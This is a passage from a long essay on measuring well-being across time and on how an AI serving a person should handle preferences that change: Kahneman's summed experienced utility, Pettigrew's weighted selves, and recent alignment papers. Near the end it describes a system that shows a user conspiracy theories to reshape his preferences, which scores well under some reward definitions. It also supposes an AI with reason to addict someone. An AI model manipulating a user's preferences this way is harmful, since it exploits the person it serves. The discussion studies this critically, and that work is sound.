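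In a passage that Kahneman and colleagues quote, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined in 1881 "an ideally perfect instrument, a psychophysical machine" that continuously registers the height of a person's pleasure. A pointer rises and falls with the pleasure, tracing a curve on a surface that moves past at a steady speed. The amount of happiness between two times is the area between the curve and the zero line, so ten minutes at 3 contain as much happiness as five minutes at 6.

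Nobody has built Edgeworth's instrument, though the dial in the cold-water experiment was a crude version of it. Kahneman and colleagues argue that pleasure is no harder to measure in principle than loudness or warmth, which are just as private. Their measure also needs a fixed zero. If you put one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water, both eventually feel neither hot nor cold. They say pleasure has a similar neutral point, which feels the same whatever produces it.

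The zero point matters whenever two episodes differ in length. Suppose Ana gives an hour of easy listening a steady 1 and a ten-minute song a steady 5. The totals are 60 and 50, so the hour scores higher. But if she feels neutral at 2, the hour was mildly unpleasant throughout, and the totals become −60 and 30.

### From axioms to a sum

Ana could also judge an episode by its average or its best moment. Kahneman and colleagues give a reason for adding instead, by deriving it from simpler principles. Let f be the record of an episode, so that f(t) is how she feels at time t, and let f & g be the episode f followed by the episode g. The symbol ≽ means "has at least as much total utility as", and ∼ means "has the same total utility as". There are three axioms:

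1. A neutral stretch changes nothing. If she feels neither good nor bad throughout n, then f & n ∼ f.
2. Raising any moment never lowers the total. If f and g are equally long and f(t) ≥ g(t) at every moment, then f ≽ g.
3. Replacing a part by a better part improves the whole. If f ≽ g, then f & h ≽ g & h and h & f ≽ h & g, and if f is strictly better than g, the whole is strictly better too.

Their first theorem says that, under some technical conditions such as continuity, these axioms hold exactly when the total ranks episodes by

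∫ v(f(t)) dt

Here v is a function that converts each feeling into a value. It gives a neutral feeling the value 0 and never falls as the feeling improves. The only measurements the theorem requires are Ana's reports of which of two moments felt better and which moments felt neutral. She doesn't have to say how much better one moment felt than another.

The second theorem replaces the third axiom with a stronger one: if two episodes both receive the same boost in feeling for the same length of time, their ranking does not change. The total then ranks episodes by

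∫ f(t) dt

which is the area under Edgeworth's curve, with no conversion. This requires differences in instant utility to be meaningful. Since the boost can come at a different point in each episode, the axiom implies that an extra point of pain for a minute costs the same whether it takes Ana from 0 to 1 or from 5 to 6.

Suppose Ana can have ten minutes of pain at level 6, or the same ten minutes followed by five at level 2. The long version raises total pain from 60 to 70 but lowers the peak-end score from 6 to 4. The first two axioms show that the long version cannot be better. By the first, adding five neutral minutes to the short version leaves its total utility unchanged. By the second, making those minutes painful cannot raise that total. The same reasoning applies at other pain levels, as long as the extra minutes are worse than neutral.

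A choice between ten minutes at 6 and thirty minutes at 3 does depend on the numbers. A plain sum gives 60 and 90, so the shorter pain is better. If v squares the intensity of each minute, the scores are 360 and 270, and the longer pain is better. The first theorem allows both answers, just as Harriet could square her feelings and still be adding, and only the second rules out squaring. So a machine needs more information about Ana's scale to make this choice than to compare Ben's two trials in the cold water.

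The order of the moments doesn't affect the total, though most people prefer a series of dental treatments that gets milder. Kahneman and colleagues reply that any effect of order should already appear in how the moments feel. For example, a strenuous walk may be a better way to spend the afternoon than reading if you worked at a computer all morning, but not if you played tennis. Adding up feelings accounts for this because tired legs make the walk less pleasant, while adding up fixed scores for walking and reading would miss it. The reply covers only effects that a person feels. If Ana would feel the same during each treatment in either order but still prefers the order that gets milder, her preference doesn't affect the total.

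Late moments also count as much as early ones in the total. An hour of pleasure followed by eleven hours of misery is worth having only if the pleasure is, on average, more than eleven times as intense as the misery. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that addicts who don't regret their addiction are neglecting how long the pleasure and the misery each last.

### More utility, or more of what she wants?

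The axioms rank episodes by total utility, not by Ana's preferences. Kahneman and colleagues offer two ways to understand this ranking. One is that judging a past experience is a mental task with right and wrong answers, like grammar or deduction. On this reading, Ana is mistaken if she says the fifteen minutes contained less pain than the ten, but not if she gets the total right and wants the fifteen minutes anyway.

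On their other reading, the total is what a benevolent planner would maximise. A machine can act on this reading only if the planner first makes the separate value judgement that the paper requires. No theorem establishes that judgement, so the machine's answer is still not based purely on preferences.

It could be, if Ana accepted the axioms as a description of her own preferences. She could read ≽ as "I would like this at least as much as" and go through the axioms one by one. At the dentist's she might accept them all, since extra pain gets her nothing she wants. For her career she might reject the third, because she thinks a dull year is worth more before a success than after one. As Russell argued, nothing obliges her to care about sums. The machine would then have a purely preferentist reason to add up her moments at the dentist's, but no such reason when helping her choose a job.

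### Memories are moments too

The total can include moments after an event ends. Kahneman and colleagues allow a single outcome to consist of several separate episodes, such as a safari in Kenya and the later evenings of showing slides and telling stories. Those evenings are also experiences, so their pleasures count toward the total.

In *Back to Kahneman*, the behavioural scientist Daniel Read (2025) distinguishes remembered utility, a judgement about the past, from what he calls remembering utility, the feeling of looking back. Rating last year's colonoscopy 4 out of 10 is a judgement, while a shudder at the thought of it is a feeling that Edgeworth's instrument would record. The instrument would also record anticipation. In Read's example of a party, the pleasure begins with the invitation and continues in fond memories after the hangover has passed.

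As with Ben's milder memory of the cold water, counting these feelings can remove the conflict between the selves when the extra pain is small. The gentler ending to a colonoscopy added about a minute of pain at 1.7 and lowered remembered discomfort by half a point. Suppose it also made every later minute of thinking about the examination half a point less unpleasant. This is a guess, since the patients rated the examination and not their thoughts about it. Then about 1.7 / 0.5 = 3.4 minutes of such thoughts would offset the added pain. A patient who lies awake before her next appointment could easily spend longer than that, and the longer procedure would then leave her with less total discomfort as well as a milder memory.

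Ana's symphony is a harder case. Monday's concert with the screech totalled 166 and Tuesday's background music 60, so the memory of Monday would have to subtract more than 106 points to reverse the order. If Tuesday left no feelings behind, that would take more than 53 minutes of annoyance at −2. But Read notes that people can enjoy looking back on a bad experience, and Ana may get a good story out of the screech. Counting her memories would then raise Monday's total further above Tuesday's, making the totals conflict even more with her choice.

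Recollection matters more for people who do more of it. Kahneman had spent little time remembering Antarctica, and he told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018) that he had little empathy for people who relive their holidays. An AI designed as if everyone were like him would undervalue the wedding of someone who thinks about it every week.

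### Can an episode have a total of its own?

Once memories count, it is hard to say where an episode stops. Read argues that the party never entirely stops affecting how the guest feels. We could give the party a score that holds in any life only if we knew that it left the rest of that life unchanged, a condition he calls personal independence. He couldn't think of any episode that meets this condition. A painful colonoscopy doesn't, because it can discourage a patient from having another. Measuring for longer captures more of the consequences, but it misses some unless it covers the whole life. Edgeworth himself wanted the sum to continue "to the infinitely future time".

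Read also requires the measurement to be comprehensive, meaning it must capture everything the person feels at that moment. A guest asked how happy she is may report how much she is enjoying the party and leave out her worry about a medical test. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity.

He concludes that unless we measure a whole life, which nobody yet knows how to do, there may be few or no cases in which we can confidently say that people chose wrongly because another option had a better total. This seems too pessimistic about choices between two similar options. To compare them, a machine needs to know only how Ana's life would differ between them, and most of her life may be the same either way. In the cold-water experiment, the one after-effect that Kahneman and colleagues report is that students felt more intense relief after the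 short trial, which also had the better total. For the long trial to be better overall, some other after-effect would have to outweigh both that relief and the extra half minute of pain.

The objection is much stronger for choices such as whether to have a child. Almost all the effects that matter come later, and having a child changes how the person feels about everything else, so the machine would be guessing at nearly the whole sum.

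Even a perfect measurement might leave out something that matters. Read gives the example of Vincent van Gogh, who, according to legend, struggled all his life to master his art and got no reward for it. His moments might add up to less happiness than those of a contented but unremarkable man, yet he might have preferred his own life. Showing him Edgeworth's curve would not necessarily change his mind, because he could know exactly how both lives felt and still prefer his own.

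### Kahneman changes his mind

For years Kahneman would have sided with the experiencing self, because he regarded experience as the reality and people's evaluations of their lives as biased judgements about it. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) warned that the way people look back on episodes can give them "absurd preferences".

In *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explored whether governments could use the same measure. Economists often value something like a cleaner river by asking people what they would pay for it. But people are bad at predicting how a change will feel. They underestimate how much they will get used to it, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, an error called the focusing illusion. Kahneman and Sugden considered an alternative, the day reconstruction method, in which people divide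 the previous day into episodes and report how they felt in each.

A preferentist can also use such measurements. Kahneman and colleagues note that most people are surprised to learn that paraplegics are not always miserable, perhaps because they imagine the tragedy of becoming paralysed rather than the years of living with paralysis. If Ana refuses an operation only because it might paralyse her and she is sure that paralysis would make her miserable for life, reports from people who live with it could correct her forecast. She would still be free to refuse for other reasons, such as wanting to climb mountains.

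In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman no longer judged well-being by the experiencing self alone. He held that a theory of well-being must take into account what people want, a view Russell quotes with approval. But he also rejected theories based only on what people think of their lives and not on how they feel while living them.

By 2018 Kahneman was putting more emphasis on what people want. Studies using the day reconstruction method had found that people greatly enjoy time with friends, and on *Conversations with Tyler*, Cowen asked him why they don't spend more time with them. Kahneman answered that people do not maximise happiness in that sense: "They actually want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives." This was one of the reasons he had left the field. Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy*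 explains that he was distinguishing happiness, a passing experience, from satisfaction, which builds up over a long time as people achieve goals and make a life they admire.

Kahneman later explained that he had given up on happiness as the solution, been baffled by the problem, and moved on to other work, without putting life satisfaction in its place. He was troubled that his theory of well-being did not match what people wanted for themselves. This mismatch is a problem only for someone who thinks, as a preferentist does, that what people want has some authority. A hedonist need not be troubled by it, because he thinks people can want the wrong things.

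His reason for thinking that people want satisfaction is less convincing. He told Cowen that the moment is gone at once and that memory is "the only thing we get to keep". This might explain why people want good memories, but being satisfied with your life is different from having good memories of it. Ana could remember last year as a series of exhausting evenings and still be satisfied with it because she finished her degree. The peak-end rule describes how people rate an episode such as a colonoscopy, so it does not show that her satisfaction with her degree is a mistake, or that she would choose that satisfaction over happier evenings.

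### What people say they would choose

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked 2,699 people to choose between pairs of options and to predict which would give them greater well-being. There were 13 scenarios. In one, a job paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while another paid $140,000 and allowed about six. Across the study, people chose the option with the higher predicted well-being 83% of the time. When they didn't, they leaned in a consistent direction, as the answers about the two jobs show:

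| Group | Chose the job they expected to be better for their well-being | Expected more well-being from sleep but chose the money | Expected more well-being from the money but chose sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in a Denver waiting room | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| National telephone sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell students | 75% | 23% | 1% |

Carelessness does not explain the pattern. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, with little more than enjoyment at stake, only 5% of the students chose against their prediction. Asking both questions may have encouraged some people to give different answers, but the gap was only about a third smaller when each person answered just one.

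The students also said which option would be better for eleven other parts of life. Their answers about their own happiness predicted their choices far better than any of their other answers, but a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status also had some influence. So a machine that served only their happiness would usually choose as they did, but would sometimes override something else they cared about.

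The wording of the well-being question mattered, in a way that slightly favours Kahneman. People in the Denver group chose against their predicted life satisfaction 11% of the time and against their predicted happiness 17% of the time. Their choices followed satisfaction more closely, but nobody had to give up one for the other.

Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, found the opposite preference with a different design. They gave 6,437 people in Britain and 6,555 in the United States short descriptions of pairs of lives. One life was better in one kind of well-being (feeling happy, being satisfied with life, or finding it worthwhile), and the other was better in income, health, family, career or education. For example, in one life you might be satisfied but not have enough money to get by, while in the other you have enough money but are dissatisfied. About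 three fifths of people chose the life with more well-being, though they were much less likely to do so when it meant poor health. People gave up other goods more readily to feel happy than to be satisfied with life.

This is only indirect evidence against Kahneman's claim, because participants never had to choose between a happier life and a more satisfying one. Adler and colleagues inferred which mattered more by comparing how often people chose each one over things like income and health. A person who would give up a career for happiness but not for satisfaction probably values happiness more. But the method can't show whether she would choose an enjoyable life that disappoints her over a hard one that she is proud of.

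Paul Dolan, one of the three, has reported a more direct test with a few hundred students at the London School of Economics. About 60% said they would choose high life satisfaction over day-to-day happiness, and 40% said the opposite. He does not claim the students represent anyone else. Most of the Americans in Mogilner and Norton's study, by contrast, preferred a life that felt happy at the time to one they would look back on happily. Feeling happy about the past is not quite the same as being satisfied with your life, so both results may be right.

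All these people were imagining choices that had no consequences for them. Adler and colleagues describe a later study by Benjamin and others of American medical graduates, whose rankings of hospital training programmes helped decide where they would go. Considerations such as prestige and stress had quite different weights in the rankings than in the graduates' predictions of their own well-being. So even when the choice would affect years of their lives, they did not simply choose what they expected to make them happiest or most satisfied.

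People's circumstances also affect what they choose. LSE's *Would you choose to be happy*, a summary of the work by Adler and colleagues, notes that richer people generally preferred money to happiness. If Ana's machine had no information about her except that she was a student like Dolan's, it could start with a probability of 0.6 that she would choose satisfaction. But if it gave every such student the more satisfying life without asking, it would be wrong about two in five of them.

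## Giving each self a weight: Pettigrew's proposal and its rivals

The machine could avoid that mistake by asking each student. But a student who chooses satisfaction at 20 may wish at 40 that she had chosen happier days, leaving the machine with two sincere answers from one person. Pettigrew (2018), whom Russell cites, faced this problem when deciding whether to adopt a child. He explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that he knew parenthood might change what he valued, so he could choose by his current values or by the ones he might come to have.

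### A person as a group

His answer is to combine them. Pettigrew treats a person as something like a company whose members are her past, present and future selves. A self, in this sense, is the person at one particular time. Her present self makes the decisions, as a chief executive does, but on behalf of the whole group. She should choose the option a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × Σᵢ αₛᵢ Uₛᵢ(a)

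Here, s is one way things might turn out, including how her values develop, and P(s | a) is how likely she now thinks s is if she chooses a. Uₛᵢ(a) is how much she values that outcome at time i, and αₛᵢ is the weight of her self at that time. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 within each outcome.

One of his examples is a woman choosing between police work and a job in conservation. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joins the police, the work will change her, and she will come to value it at 10. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay as they are. Suppose she gives her present self a weight of α, her future self 1 − α, and her past selves nothing. Police work then scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5, so she should join the police if α is less than 5/7.

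The formula averages her values across her selves but uses only her current beliefs. All her selves want true beliefs, so none can object if she relies on her best current information, but they could object if she relied only on her current values.

### The third trial again

Ben's choice in the cold-water experiment fits the same pattern. Suppose that while his hand is in the water he values the short trial at −8 and the long one at −11, and that afterwards he values them at −8 and −6. If Ben in the water has a weight of α, the two trials score:

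- Short trial: −8α − 8(1 − α) = −8
- Long trial: −11α − 6(1 − α) = −6 − 5α

The long trial ranks higher exactly when α is below 0.4. A machine that weighted the two selves equally would give him the short trial, even though he asks for the long one whenever he looks back.

The scores assume that Ben has seen the chart of both trials and that his two selves still disagree.

If each self is weighted by how long it exists, Ben in the water gets a weight of less than one ten-millionth, because he is there for 90 seconds and may live for another 50 years. The long trial would then win easily, and so would a far more painful trial that left a slightly better memory. For the remembering self, the machine could instead count only the time Ben later spends thinking about the trial. If that time is T seconds, α is 90 / (90 + T), and the long trial wins if T is more than 135.

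Weighting by time has a further difficulty. Pettigrew assumes that every outcome contains the same number of selves and leaves other cases for later work, but the long trial contains 30 more seconds of Ben in the water than the short one.

### Why an average?

A group could combine its members' values in many other ways, such as taking the median. Pettigrew argues for the average on the grounds that the group's values should be no further from its members' values than they have to be. He calls this the principle of minimal mutilation.

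Applying the principle requires a measure of distance, and Pettigrew sets out five conditions that such a measure should meet. One is that two people do not move further apart when they form identical opinions about something new. Only ordinary straight-line distance, and measures that rank distances in the same order, meet all five. He then uses a theorem that a compromise is a weighted average of the members' values if and only if no other compromise is closer to every member's values.

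In Ben's case, we can write each self's values as a point, with the short trial first. Ben in the water is at (−8, −11) and Ben afterwards is at (−8, −6). The weighted averages are the points on the line between them. The point (−5, −9) is off the line, about 3.6 from Ben in the water and 4.2 from Ben afterwards. The point (−8, −9) is on the line and closer to both, at distances of 2 and 3.

The theorem rules out points off the line but doesn't favour any point on it, so the machine cannot use it to determine whether α is above or below 0.4. Ben in the water also probably doesn't care how close the group's numbers are to his own, because he wants to get his hand out. Someone who thought the worst-off self deserved extra concern could accept the theorem's result about distances and still reject averaging.

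### Two selves on one scale

The average is meaningless unless both selves use the same scale. As Pettigrew points out, nobody would work out the Earth's average temperature by combining Celsius readings from the north with Fahrenheit readings from the south.

Suppose Ben's feelings in the water are really k times as strong as his numbers suggest, so that the machine should replace −8 and −11 with −8k and −11k. The long trial now wins only if

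α < 2 / (2 + 3k)

With k = 1 the threshold is 0.4, as before. Doubling the scale lowers it to 0.25, and halving the scale raises it to about 0.57. With equal weights, the machine would therefore switch from the short trial to the long one if it halved the scale for Ben in the water.

The zero point matters too, because Ben after the long trial and Ben after the short trial are different selves, and only one of them will exist. If Ben after the long trial used a scale that sat three points lower, his −6 would appear as −9, and the long trial would lose under any weights.

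One simple remedy is to give every self's worst outcome a score of 0 and its best a score of 1. Pettigrew rejects this with the example of a man who keeps imagining more horrifying tortures. Each new worst case gets the score of 0 and raises the score of everything above it, including a lemon ice cream. Similarly, if Ben in the water imagined something much worse than cold water, the gap between his scores for the two trials would shrink, and he would lose influence over the choice.

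Pettigrew prefers to ask people to compare changes. Suppose that in the water Ben valued a quick dip at −6 and the long trial at −11, a difference of five points. If he can say afterwards that the long trial has risen in his estimation by the same amount, its later score is −6 on the original scale. A second comparison of this kind fixes the rest of the scale.

This seems reasonable for someone looking back on a change of career. It is less reassuring for Ben, because he has to remember how strongly he felt in the water, and the experiment shows that people remember this badly. If he remembers the pain as milder than it was, the scale for the self who felt it will also be too small. The dial readings would help, but they recorded how much the water hurt, not how much he wanted to get out.

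### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew thinks that rationality places almost no limits on the weights. He suggests factors a person might consider when setting them, all based on Parfit's idea that we have reason to care more about the selves we are more closely connected to. Two selves may be closely connected because they share memories and beliefs, because they value the same things, or because one has made sacrifices for the other.

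Pettigrew's example of sacrifice is a young woman who always wanted to be a musician. She stayed home to study while her friends went out, so that she could earn a living with other skills. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. Those evenings of work earned her a university place, and Pettigrew argues that she owes the wishes of her earlier selves at least some weight. Ben's later self also benefits from a sacrifice, since the extra half minute in the water gives him a milder memory. But by then he can do nothing to shorten the trial, so the machine has to give due weight beforehand to the self in the water.

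The other two considerations suggest fairly equal weights for Ben's selves, because they are minutes apart and share nearly all their memories and most of their values. With α near 0.5, the weighting favors the short trial.

Pettigrew has two objections to giving all selves equal weight in every case. One is that a person might feel alienated from her own decisions if selves fifty years away counted as much as she does now. The other is that equal weights can make it too attractive to change one's values to suit the world. For example, suppose a woman in an oppressive society has one past, one present and one future self. If she campaigns for reform, all three value the result at 4. If she gives up, her past and present selves value the result at 2, but her future self comes to approve of the oppression and values the result at 9. Giving up averages 4.33 and campaigning averages 4, so under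 equal weights she should give up, a conclusion Pettigrew finds intolerable.

If a person gives extra weight to whichever self is making the decision, her preferences can reverse over time. Ben might pay £1 before the trial to guarantee himself the long version, then pay another £1 once he is in the water to be let out after 60 seconds. He would have spent £2 on the short trial, which he could have had for free. Many economists see such a loss as a sign of irrationality. Pettigrew does not, because he thinks a person can reasonably change both her values and the weights she gives them.

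### Letting the present decide

A simpler rule is for the machine to follow whatever the person prefers now. Pettigrew tests this idea on a man whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is 90, if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the rides today and will probably hate them at 90. If the machine followed his present taste for rides, it would buy the trip. But a defender of the rule can reply that the man now prefers to enjoy himself at 90, and so now prefers to keep his £50.

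The rule does worse when someone's deeper values change. Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants and asks his wife to promise never to cancel it, even if he begs her to. Years later, having lost his ideals, he begs her to cancel it. A rule that followed his present preference would have her do so, but Parfit thinks she should keep her promise. For Ben, the rule gives one answer before the trial and the opposite answer during it.

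In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished what a person wants now for a later time from what she will want at that later time for that time. He thought a prudent person gives priority to what she will want then. Suppose you prefer lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, and someone asks you on Monday what to deliver on Friday. You should order the chocolate. Pettigrew, who came up with this example, agrees with Hare about cases like it.

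Hare's rule counts Ben's wish in each second of the trial to be out of pain in that second. It also counts any later wish to be free of an unpleasant memory while he is having it. It excludes his later wish that the trial had gone differently, because that wish is about an earlier time. The short trial is therefore better under this rule unless the memory of it keeps troubling him. The rule is a good way for a preferentist to protect the experiencing self.

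The rule handles long projects less well. Pettigrew describes a novelist who badly wants to have written a book the whole time she is writing it, but who will stop caring about it once it is finished. She never gets what she wants while she still wants it. Under a rule that counted only whether her wishes at each moment were met at that moment, she should not start, though it seems reasonable for her to write the book.

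### Counting the whole life

Parfit approaches the problem from the other direction in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines offering to make someone addicted to a drug. She would wake each morning with a very strong desire for an injection, and the desire would become painful if she had to wait more than an hour. But she would always have enough of the drug to inject it at once. Neither the desire nor the injection would be pleasant or unpleasant in itself.

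If what is good for her is the total of her satisfied desires, each weighted by its strength, she should accept the addiction. A desire of strength 9 satisfied every morning would add 3,285 points a year, so an AI that added up satisfied desires one by one would have a reason to addict her. Parfit expects most people to refuse. A preferentist view that counts only global preferences also implies that she should refuse, because she prefers a life without the addiction and took all those satisfied mornings into account in forming that preference.

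Global preferences deal well with the drug, but they are less help with 30 seconds of cold water, because Ben may have no view about his life as a whole that settles the question. A machine that counted only global preferences might also overlook someone's desperate wish for a pain to stop, because the pain was too brief to affect how she wanted her life to go. And global preferences can change like any others. In Mogilner and Norton's study, people's answers depended on the length of the period they were asked to consider.

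Some choices leave a person unhappy with her decision whatever she does. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist considers someone who will wish she were single if she marries, and will wish she had married if she stays single. He concludes that she should compare how she would feel about being married, if she married, with how she would feel about being single, if she stayed single, and ignore how she would have felt about a life she never leads.

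The formula for weighted selves has the same feature, which Pettigrew illustrates with two pills. The first makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. The second makes you hate both, but hate the chocolate slightly less. You can have the first pill followed by lemon, or the second followed by chocolate. If you choose the first option, you will wish you had been given chocolate, whereas if you choose the second, you will be glad you were. But the first option is better because you will love what you eat, so a machine that only minimised regret would choose wrongly.

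### Brandt's doubt

The American philosopher Richard Brandt doubted that any such rule could work. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he argued that once desires change, it is no longer clear what it means to satisfy them as far as possible. A six-year-old boy may want to celebrate his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. Nobody thinks his parents should plan for this, even though it is one of his desires. Brandt concluded that benevolent people should aim at happiness instead.

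In later work that Pettigrew quotes, Brandt suggests that we ignore past desires when we choose for ourselves. One difficult case for this view is a lifelong atheist, here called Bill, who becomes terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. If his past values count for nothing, he should call one. Pettigrew doubts that Bill's values have changed. He thinks fear is interfering with the usual connection between what Bill values and what he does, much as an urge for chocolate interferes when someone offers you a box of chocolates.

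This is plausible about Bill, but the same reasoning could leave the experiencing self with no weight at all. Someone could treat Ben's wish for the towel as an urge produced by pain rather than something he values. That reading needs evidence, such as Ben telling the machine beforehand that he will probably lose his nerve and would like encouragement to continue.

The formula resolves part of Brandt's doubt. Given a common scale and a set of weights, "satisfy this person's changing desires" is a clear instruction. But many sets of weights are possible, and each gives the instruction a different meaning.

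### Can the person settle it herself?

Ben wants the short trial while he is in the water and the long one afterwards. Each rule adds a premise that doesn't follow from these facts alone: that the present decides, that each moment decides for itself, that only the whole life counts, or that the first self has a weight of 0.5.

A natural way to get the premise would be to ask Ben which of his preferences he wants to be guided by. People often have preferences about their preferences. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who enjoys reality television but would rather enjoy Handel. That person might also have a third level of preference, and wish to be at peace with their lowbrow tastes.

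But these higher-order preferences, like Ana's rules for the dentist's chair, can depend on when the machine asks. So can any third-level preference about which of them should prevail, and Pettigrew warns of an infinite regress. He also sees no reason why the higher level should win. Someone who dislikes her own taste in television could remove the conflict by changing the taste or by ceasing to dislike it.

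A short calculation, which is not in the book, shows when the regress is harmful. Suppose Ben in the water thinks that his weight should be 1, and Ben afterwards thinks it should be 0. If the machine averages their opinions and gives the first a weight of β, the result is

α = 1 × β + 0 × (1 − β) = β

The machine needed α and now needs β, which is the same question one level up.

Now suppose each of them allows the other some say. Ben in the water thinks his weight should be 0.9, and Ben afterwards thinks it should be 0.3. Averaging gives

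α = 0.9β + 0.3(1 − β) = 0.3 + 0.6β

If the two selves hold the same opinions at every level, the machine can find β in the same way and repeat the method at each higher level. Each step multiplies the influence of the starting point by 0.6, so the answer converges to 0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. Since this is above 0.4, Ben gets the short trial.

So the regress can end if neither self demands complete control. Even then, the machine has assumed, without Ben saying so, that averaging is the right way to combine his opinions about weights.

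### What kind of premise is it?

A preferentist can reply that the missing premise specifies what it means for someone with changing preferences to get what she wants, and makes no claim about what is good for her. If so, a machine that uses the premise could still give a purely preferentist answer.

We can test the reply by changing what Ben wants and checking whether the premise still applies. A rule that gives the self in the water a weight of 0.5 works just as well if Ben enjoys cold water and hates remembering it. An instruction to ignore any wish for needless pain would not be as neutral. The rules of Hare, Parfit and Pettigrew all pass this test because they sort preferences by when a person holds them or how much of her life they cover, not by whether what she wants is worthwhile.

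But the premise does more than explain what satisfaction is. Some questions about timing do help explain that. For example, what would satisfy Parfit's wish to swim at moonrise depends on whether the wish is conditional on his still feeling like it then. In Ben's case, everyone can agree that the short trial satisfies him in the water and disappoints him afterwards. The rules differ on which disappointment matters more, and a definition of "satisfy" can't settle that.

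The reasons for adopting a rule can also include a judgement about what is good. Someone who rejects the drug because a life of injections would be no better for the addict is making a claim about her good, while someone who rejects it because she would prefer not to be addicted is appealing to a fact about her preferences. Pettigrew acknowledges that the few constraints he places on weights are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones, and his complaint about the woman who learns to approve of oppression is plainly moral.

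The premise is perhaps most like a voting system. A country can choose proportional representation without choosing a party, but it can't choose its first voting system by counting votes, because it would need a system to count them. Similarly, a rule for weighing Ben's selves need not include any view about whether pain is bad, but his preferences alone can't select the rule. No answer to Ben's conflict is purely preferentist if such an answer must rest only on facts about preferences, but several are if it only has to be free of judgments about what is good for him.

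The second standard seems fairer. Russell's machine would need a rule for settling conflicts, but not a second objective such as pleasure. Often the rule could be inexact. If every reasonable weight for Ben in the water lies between 0.5 and 0.8, he should have the short trial, and the machine need not decide which weight is right. If both selves prefer the same option, as Ana's would with a recording that has no screech, the weights make no difference.

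### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would give up the search for weights. They criticise the assumption that an AI serves a person properly by satisfying her preferences as far as possible. In their view, this treats preferences as complete, unchanging, and independent of her situation and of other people. If her preferences change, or conflict from one context to another, it is unclear what the AI should do. They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often when they have to choose.

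They propose that an AI should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. A dental machine might have a rule to explain the procedure first and stop whenever the patient raises her hand. It could follow that rule without knowing whether the weight given to one of her selves was above or below 0.4.

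A preferentist has an answer to one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objections, that standard reward functions cannot express preferences about how things unfold because they score one state at a time. The peak-end score became an ordinary sum of rewards once the state included a record of what had already happened. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend richer models that can represent such preferences.

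Their point about incomplete preferences is harder to answer. Ben may have no exchange rate between a second of pain and a better memory, in which case the −11 and the −6 are more precise than his actual preferences. Pettigrew accepts that representing a person's values may sometimes require a set of utility functions instead of one. The threshold might then be 0.25 under some functions and 0.57 under others, so a weight of 0.4 would leave the choice undecided.

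Negotiated norms raise the question of timing again, because patients would presumably discuss the rule about raising a hand while they were comfortable. If they agreed on the rule because they preferred it that day, they would have given the self in pain only as much weight as they felt like giving it then. A defender of norms can reply that the rule rests on the reason that anyone in pain should have a way to stop it, not on a count of preferences. That is a good reason, but it is a judgement about how to treat people, so the rule would not be purely preferentist. This need not trouble Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want to go beyond preferences.

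Ana might be troubled if she had told the machine at breakfast to ignore her complaints at the dentist's and it stopped anyway when she raised her hand. A machine that followed the agreed norm would do this unless the norm let patients make exceptions for themselves.

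## Models in which the person's standards change with time

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Her assistant has the same problem as Ana's machine at the dentist's. The paper, which Russell wrote with four other researchers, keeps preferences as the machine's target, but its model lets them change, including through the machine's own actions.

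The starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning. The world is in a state s, the machine takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with some probability. A fixed function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for each step. The machine searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward.

Carroll and colleagues add a second variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she would evaluate a step, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), and the next θ depends partly on what the machine does. Any of these reward functions can be used to score any step, even one that the person lives through in a different cognitive state. For example, the standards Ben holds afterwards can be used to score the seconds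 he spent in the cold water, and the standards he holds in the water can be used to score an ending he has not reached.

If one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the AI can follow it. When no such policy exists, the situation is called "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide which reward function to use.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. He scores the two actions like this:

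| | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, four definitions of what it means to serve Bob give these totals:

| Definition | Whose standards score each step | Leave him alone | Show him the theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at that step | 30 | 100 |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
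| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at that step without the system | 30 | −300 |

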